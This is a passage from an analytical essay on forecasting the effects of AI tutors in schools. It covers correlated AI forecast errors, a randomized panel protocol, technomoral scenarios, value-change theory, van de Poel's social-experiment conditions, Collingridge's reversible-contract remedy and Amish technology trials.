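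The committee can identify members who are persistently too optimistic or pessimistic by scoring their forecasts on questions that will be settled soon, such as how many schools will pay for an AI tutor in 2027. These scores don't show how well anyone forecasts ten years ahead.

Asking several AI models may give the committee little protection from the errors of any one of them, because the models tend to make similar errors. Spiro compared the errors of three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance that events would happen. By the earlier formula for shared errors, averaging three such models reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

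Spiro's figure partly reflects how uncertain the questions were, since two forecasters who both say 50% make the same error whatever happens. Newer models may also differ more from each other. Even so, the committee would probably gain more from adding a different kind of source, such as a trend formula or a panel of teachers, than from another chatbot.

### A protocol for the committee

The committee could combine these methods in one study, but its own membership is too small for a useful comparison. Suppose people's forecasts typically vary by 20 percentage points. If six of twelve members saw AI advice, the difference between the two halves' average forecasts would have a margin of error of about 26 points. With 100 people in each half, the margin would be about 6 points, so the committee would recruit an outside panel of 200.

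1. The committee fixes the question: what is the chance that, in June 2036, at least half of the country's pupils will spend most of their lesson time with an AI tutor? It also writes down what "better off" means, including results in an exam without the tutor.
2. It recruits 100 people who use AI most days and 100 who rarely or never do. Each group includes teachers, parents, economists and technical staff. Everyone declares their interests and their AI use.
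3. Panelists privately look up a base rate, then write down a first estimate and their reasons, without using AI.
4. They all read the same studies, without AI summaries, and make a second estimate.
5. A random half of each group sees an AI forecast of 68% with its reasons, and lists its hidden assumptions. The other half rereads the studies. Everyone then makes a final estimate.
6. Pairs who disagree strongly summarise each other's views and look for questions that the committee can score within two years. They do this last so that nobody passes on the AI's arguments before the final estimates.

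Everyone should answer in the same format, because a difference in format could easily hide any effect of AI on their answers. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages.

The committee's final report might then contain a table like this one, with invented averages:

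| Group | First estimate | After reading | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users, saw AI advice | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| Regular users, no AI advice | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Light users and non-users, saw AI advice | 38% | 42% | 54% |
| Light users and non-users, no AI advice | 39% | 43% | 43% |

The regular users began about 19 points above the others, and reading the same studies reduced the gap to 9. So some of the original disagreement seems to have come from knowing different things. The rest might come from using AI, or from whatever led some people to use it more.

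The effect of the AI advice is clearer because the committee chose at random who saw it. Final estimates averaged 57% with the advice and 47% without it. The 10-point difference is larger than the margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the table can't show whether the advice made the forecasts better or worse.

Before it sees any results, the committee should decide how to calculate its main figure. If it gives the four groups equal weight, it will report 52%. It should print the four final estimates beside that figure so a reader who distrusts the AI's forecast can use 47% instead.

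The report should use a separate table for opinions about whether pupils will be better off. Panelists could say, for example, whether they would accept children seldom learning together in return for higher exam marks. If regular users accept this much more often than other panelists, readers will know that the committee's evaluation depends partly on whom it asked.

### Influence that everyone shares

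Comparing groups of forecasters can reveal an influence only if it affects some groups more than others. Suppose AI has made every forecast in the table 15 points too high. It could have influenced even the non-users, through newspaper articles that journalists wrote with its help or benchmarks that everyone quotes. The differences between groups would then be the same as if the forecasts were correct, so comparing the groups would not reveal the error.

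Some errors that people share with AI models may predate chatbots. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters' average errors on five subjects resembled those of the AI models that Spiro tested later. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data, though five subjects are too few to establish this. If Spiro is right, people who avoid AI could make the same mistakes as people who rely on it, so agreement between the two groups would be weak evidence that their forecasts are correct.

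Dated records can show that everyone's opinion has changed since a certain year, but not whether AI changed it or whether the change was an improvement.

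## Ways to decide that depend less on foresight

The committee still has to advise schools, and it can't wait for a forecast it fully trusts. It can look for ways of deciding that do less damage if a forecast is wrong or people's values change.

### Technomoral scenarios

Marianne Boenink, Dirk Stemerding and Tsjalling Swierstra developed technomoral scenarios, which are short stories about how a technology and people's morals might change each other. The stories aren't forecasts, and writers usually produce several that can't all come true. Disputes are the main subject of the stories. Researchers at 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, complain that ordinary scenario studies describe futures without disputes and often treat moral beliefs as if they were independent of technology.

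Arnaldi's *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* divides the method into three steps. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink illustrated the method with an obesity pill, and Swierstra and Keulartz's *Obesity in 2020* tells a full story about such a pill.

1. The writers describe people's present moral views and past disputes about similar technologies. In this case, some people blamed obesity on weak will, some on food companies and office work, and some on the body.
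2. They introduce the technology and imagine the arguments about it, using kinds of argument that people have made before. In the story, the government pays for a drug for a few patients whose weight doesn't respond to diet or exercise. Other people soon buy it online to stay slim. Conservatives object that a healthy weight only counts if it takes character. Critics on the left object that the pill treats the symptoms of a badly organised society.
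3. They choose a plausible outcome. Here the pill's supporters win. People stop regarding obesity as a sin, but they also come to see exercise as a waste of time and lose interest in making food companies change. Because the pill costs money, obesity becomes a sign of poverty.

The writers can then repeat the second and third steps from the new starting point, for example by asking whether poor people will demand free pills.

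The narrator lives in 2020, agrees with the winning side and calls anyone who prefers exercise a masochist. A reader can see that the narrator judges the pill by standards that the pill helped to create. The committee could write a similar story about a parent in 2036 who thinks schools taught children in groups only to save money on teachers. Members would then have to work out how to answer that parent.

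We can now roughly check the story against drugs such as Ozempic. Freeman and Emerick report in *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality* that use of these drugs among patients without diabetes rose by 700% in four years. Brown, Devolder and colleagues found that people praised losing weight with Ozempic less than losing it through diet and exercise alone, even if the person taking the drug also dieted and exercised. Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025) argue in *Weighty matters*, much as the left-wing critics in the story do, that the drugs make social remedies for obesity seem less urgent. But in the story most users paid for the pill themselves, whereas the American government announced in November 2025 that Medicare, its health insurance for older people, would cover these drugs.

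The match is less impressive than it looks, because both objections were familiar before anyone had such a drug and the other two scenarios in *Obesity in 2020* included no pill. The method seems more useful for preparing people for arguments than for predicting which future will occur.

### Which changes of values to consider

Writers still have to choose which changes of values to imagine. In 2021 the philosopher John Danaher proposed a systematic study of possible future values, which he called axiological futurism. As Hopster explains in *Future value change* (2022), Danaher divides a moral outlook into four parts, all of which can change: what counts as good or bad, who matters morally, which values take priority, and how people should share out good things. Even a single value has several versions. For example, a society can care a lot or a little about equality of opportunity, and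 likewise about equality of outcome, which gives four combinations.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. If ten values could each gain importance, lose it or stay the same, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible futures. Danaher admits that many possibilities aren't worth studying, such as a world in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees.

Hopster would consider only realistic possibilities, which are compatible with what people already know and supported by some positive evidence, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. Nothing supports the knee-scratching world. But a society that cares less about children learning together passes the test, because people may stop valuing something they rarely do, and other values have faded, such as chastity, which lost much of its moral importance in Western countries after the 1960s.

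Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on existing lists of goods. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the late twentieth century, and an older list would have omitted it. Hopster's own test might have excluded it too, since nobody in 1900 could have pointed to a clear precedent. He suggests asking what problems a society is likely to face, because new values often develop in response to them. Someone in 1900 who asked what would happen if industry kept growing might have come closer to predicting that people would value sustainability.

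The list of realistic changes would still be long, so Hopster recommends starting with the most harmful ones, an idea he takes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has called the overturning of the Gulf Stream this century highly unlikely, but it would do so much harm that governments should probably plan for it anyway. Designers can similarly make a technology adaptable in case values change in a harmful way. If schools replace their classrooms with individual booths and parents later want group lessons back, rebuilding will be expensive. Keeping some classrooms is a cheap precaution, and the committee can recommend it without estimating how likely the change is.

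### Nordmann's objection

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argues that people should stop trying to anticipate worlds that new technology has transformed. He doesn't object to preparing for accidents in the world as it is, such as training firefighters for a plane crash at a nuclear power plant or teaching learner drivers that a child may follow a ball into the road. But the people of a transformed world will have changed along with their technology. Nordmann considers it paternalistic to judge their lives by present values, and he doesn't think anyone today can imagine holding their values.

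Nordmann also argues that speculation takes attention away from the present. Energy planners were so interested in the latest scientific advances that fracking, an old idea, took them by surprise. Calling a story a "possible future" also leads people to prepare for it when they could be asking whether they want it. He would treat imagined worlds like the places in travellers' tales. A visitor can admire some customs, dislike others and decide which to try at home, without believing that home is about to become that place.

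Defenders of speculation have answered Nordmann. David Guston fears that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help perpetuate present injustices, and he regards imagining futures as a way to exercise freedom. Rebecca Roache points out that thought experiments, which Nordmann accepts, are speculative too. Nordmann replies that thought experiments aren't meant to show what is coming. Technomoral scenarios also have a safeguard, since their writers start from past disputes and familiar arguments.

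The planners in the fracking example considered too few futures, and a wider set of scenarios might have corrected this. Nordmann's objection is stronger for technologies that nobody has built, such as his example of a mind-reading machine. Children already use AI tutors, so many of the committee's questions are about the present. But his travellers' tales suit the committee's evaluation well, because members can say whether they would want a school without group lessons before they agree on how likely one is.

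### Scenarios by people who use AI

Researchers usually write the scenarios themselves. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos instead collected short stories from 106 people in the United States about how personal chatbots would affect individuals and society. The writers also explained why those effects mattered to them. The table shows how many stories described each kind of effect, and some described more than one.

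| | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable effects | 47 | 5 |
| Undesirable effects | 40 | 26 |

Some stories about individuals described people who gained confidence or found company, and others described people who stopped thinking for themselves. The stories about society mostly described lost jobs, misinformation and similar harms. The need for characters probably encouraged people to write about individuals, but it doesn't explain why social harms were five times as common as social benefits. A committee that asked users only whether AI had helped them would miss this difference between the individual and social stories. The counts show what people hope for and fear, not how likely any of it is.

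Some participants apparently got AI to write their stories, although the researchers had told them not to and had disabled pasting. A detection program flagged the stories of 16 people, and 14 of them, about 12% of the 120 people who had written on the right subject, withdrew when the researchers contacted them. Such programs miss some AI writing and flag some human writing, so nobody knows the true share. A committee that collected stories online could easily mistake an AI model's account of AI for public opinion.

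### Treating a new technology as a social experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts that people can learn some effects of a technology only by using it. On his view, introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one, so people should ask what would make it acceptable. In 2016 he proposed sixteen conditions based on principles from medical ethics. The table applies some of them to a hypothetical city's plan to introduce an AI tutor.

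| Condition | What the city could do |
|---|---|
| Contain the risks | Start in three schools, and don't let the tutor set final marks |
| Expand gradually | Add schools only after checking the results so far |
| Monitor the effects | Test pupils without the tutor, and ask about sleep and friendships |
| Be able and willing to stop | Keep the teachers and textbooks, and name an official who must act if unaided marks fall |
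| Inform people and let them withdraw | Get the elected council's approval, and offer ordinary lessons to any pupil who leaves |
| Protect vulnerable people and repair harm | Give extra checks to pupils who struggle with reading, and free lessons to any who fall behind |

Gradual expansion limits the harm done before anyone notices a problem. Suppose the tutor seriously harms one pupil in 200. If teachers recognise the harm and connect it with the tutor, the chance of seeing at least one case among n pupils is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 39% for 100 pupils and 95% for 600. A trial with 600 pupils would harm about three of them, while an immediate launch to a million pupils would harm about 5,000. A company that releases a chatbot to the whole world on one day has no early stage in which to notice harm on a small scale.

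Stopping an experiment doesn't undo all of its effects. Even if a city can cancel a subscription in a day, a pupil who has wasted a year won't get that time back.

In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek argue that van de Poel's approach relies too little on anticipation, because participants' values may change before the results arrive. They prefer the modest kind of anticipation they tried with Google Glass.

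Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, also wants designers to anticipate how their products will influence people. A speed bump forces drivers to slow down, whereas a seat-belt alarm only persuades them to buckle up. Other designs influence people less openly, as when a coffee machine in a company's hall leads staff to chat. The designers of a tutor that always answers at once could anticipate, before any trial, that pupils might stop asking their friends for help.

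The criticism would be fair if the city measured only exam results. But van de Poel's conditions require some anticipation, since an experimenter must have reason to expect a benefit and must decide which harms to look for. The city could use technomoral scenarios to decide this, and could ask participants before the trial what they value.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma. A decision is easy to correct if people will discover a mistake quickly, the mistake does little harm in the meantime, and they can fix it at little expense. In later work he argued that mistakes are hard to correct when a technology comes in large units, takes a long time to build, needs a lot of capital and depends on special infrastructure, as nuclear power stations do. A school's subscription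 to an AI tutor is easy to cancel at first, but gets harder once exams, timetables and teacher training depend on it.

Suppose a good tutor is worth 10 points a year to a country and a bad one costs it 10 points a year. The country could sign a ten-year contract and close down the alternatives. Or it could pay an extra 2 points a year for the right to stop at any time, and for the teachers and textbooks that it would then need. If it takes two years to recognise a bad tutor, the totals over ten years are:

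| | Good tutor | Bad tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ten-year contract | +100 | −100 |
| Contract the country can end | +80 | −24 |
| No tutor | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the tutor is good, the fixed contract has an expected value of 200p − 100, and the flexible one has 104p − 24. The flexible contract is the best of the three choices when p is between about 23% and 79%. The remedy appeals to people who doubt their own judgement mainly because an error in their estimate may not change the decision. If a biased chatbot had moved the committee's estimate from 45% to 65%, for example, the committee would still choose the flexible contract.

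The drawback is that a country with a good tutor gives up 20 points for protection it never needed. It would lose even more, at 10 points a year, if it refused to start until the evidence was complete, and pupils who left school in the meantime would never benefit.

The remedy also depends on finding mistakes quickly. If the country took six years to recognise a bad tutor, the flexible contract would lose 72 points instead of 24, and would be the best choice only if p were between about 47% and 58%. Lower marks in an unaided exam might appear within two years, but a loss of friendships or perseverance could take much longer to show. By then people may have stopped minding and no longer want to cancel. The country should therefore decide in advance which results would end the contract.

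### How some Amish communities try out technology

The Amish are Christian communities in North America, well known for using horses and buggies. Scholars describe them as selective about which modern things they adopt, though many outsiders think they reject anything modern. Donald Kraybill's *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989) is about the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and other Amish communities have different rules.

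Often a farmer or business owner starts to use a new device, while neighbours and church leaders watch what it does to the family and the community. The church district, a group of a few dozen families, decides whether to allow it. Its leaders usually propose what to do, and baptised members reaffirm the district's rules twice a year, before communion. Even if a device is useful to its owner, the district judges it by whether it would weaken the family, the community or its separation from the outside world.

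Diane Zimmerman Umble tells the history of one such decision in *Holding the Line* (1996). In the early 1900s some Amish families in Lancaster County had telephones at home. Church leaders turned against them around 1910, partly because of gossip and the connection to the outside world. But people still needed to call doctors and do business, and the church later tolerated shared telephones in small sheds away from the house. A farmer could then call a vet without a telephone interrupting family meals.

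These trials have no comparison group and often no fixed end date. A device becomes hard to forbid if many members already use it before the leaders decide, which is Collingridge's power problem on a small scale.

Much of this works only because the community is small and its members share values. They see one another every day, so they can notice when somebody stops visiting. They chose baptism as adults and promised to follow the rules, and those who refuse may face exclusion. People who strongly disagree can leave, as some did around 1910 in a split partly over the telephone. This creates a selection effect, since the people who later approve of a decision are the ones who stayed. The Amish also benefit from a larger society that develops and tests new devices, runs hospitals and provides drivers for hire.

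A country can't exclude parents who buy an AI tutor, and its citizens don't agree on what schools are for. A single school could still borrow part of the method. One class would use the tutor for a term while other teachers and parents visited. The school's governors would then vote on a fixed date, using a standard they had agreed beforehand, such as whether pupils still help one another. If the default were to remove the tutor, the school couldn't keep it just because everyone had got used to it.

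### Speed, reversibility and the power to stop

| | Speed | Reversibility | Who can stop the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technomoral scenarios | Weeks, and possible before the technology exists | Nothing to reverse, since nobody has adopted anything | Nobody, because the writers can only advise |
| Social experiment | Months or years | Good while the experiment is small, though some harm is permanent | The authority that runs it, while participants can withdraw |
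| Collingridge's remedy | Adoption can start at once, at extra cost | Good as long as somebody pays to keep the alternatives | Whoever controls the contract and the budget |
| Amish trial | Often years | Good until most members use the device | The church district |

The committee could combine these methods by using scenarios to decide what a trial should measure, running the trial under van de Poel's conditions, and insisting on a contract that schools can end. The Amish example suggests giving the final decision to people who see the pupils every day.

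A trial of AI is harder to stop than a trial of a telephone in a shed. A school can end its contract for an AI tutor, but it can't prevent pupils from using the same tutor at home. The company that runs the tutor can also change the model partway through the trial, so pupils may end up using a different tutor from the one their parents approved. The contract would have to fix the version for the length of the trial, or require the company to announce each change so that the school could test the tutor again.
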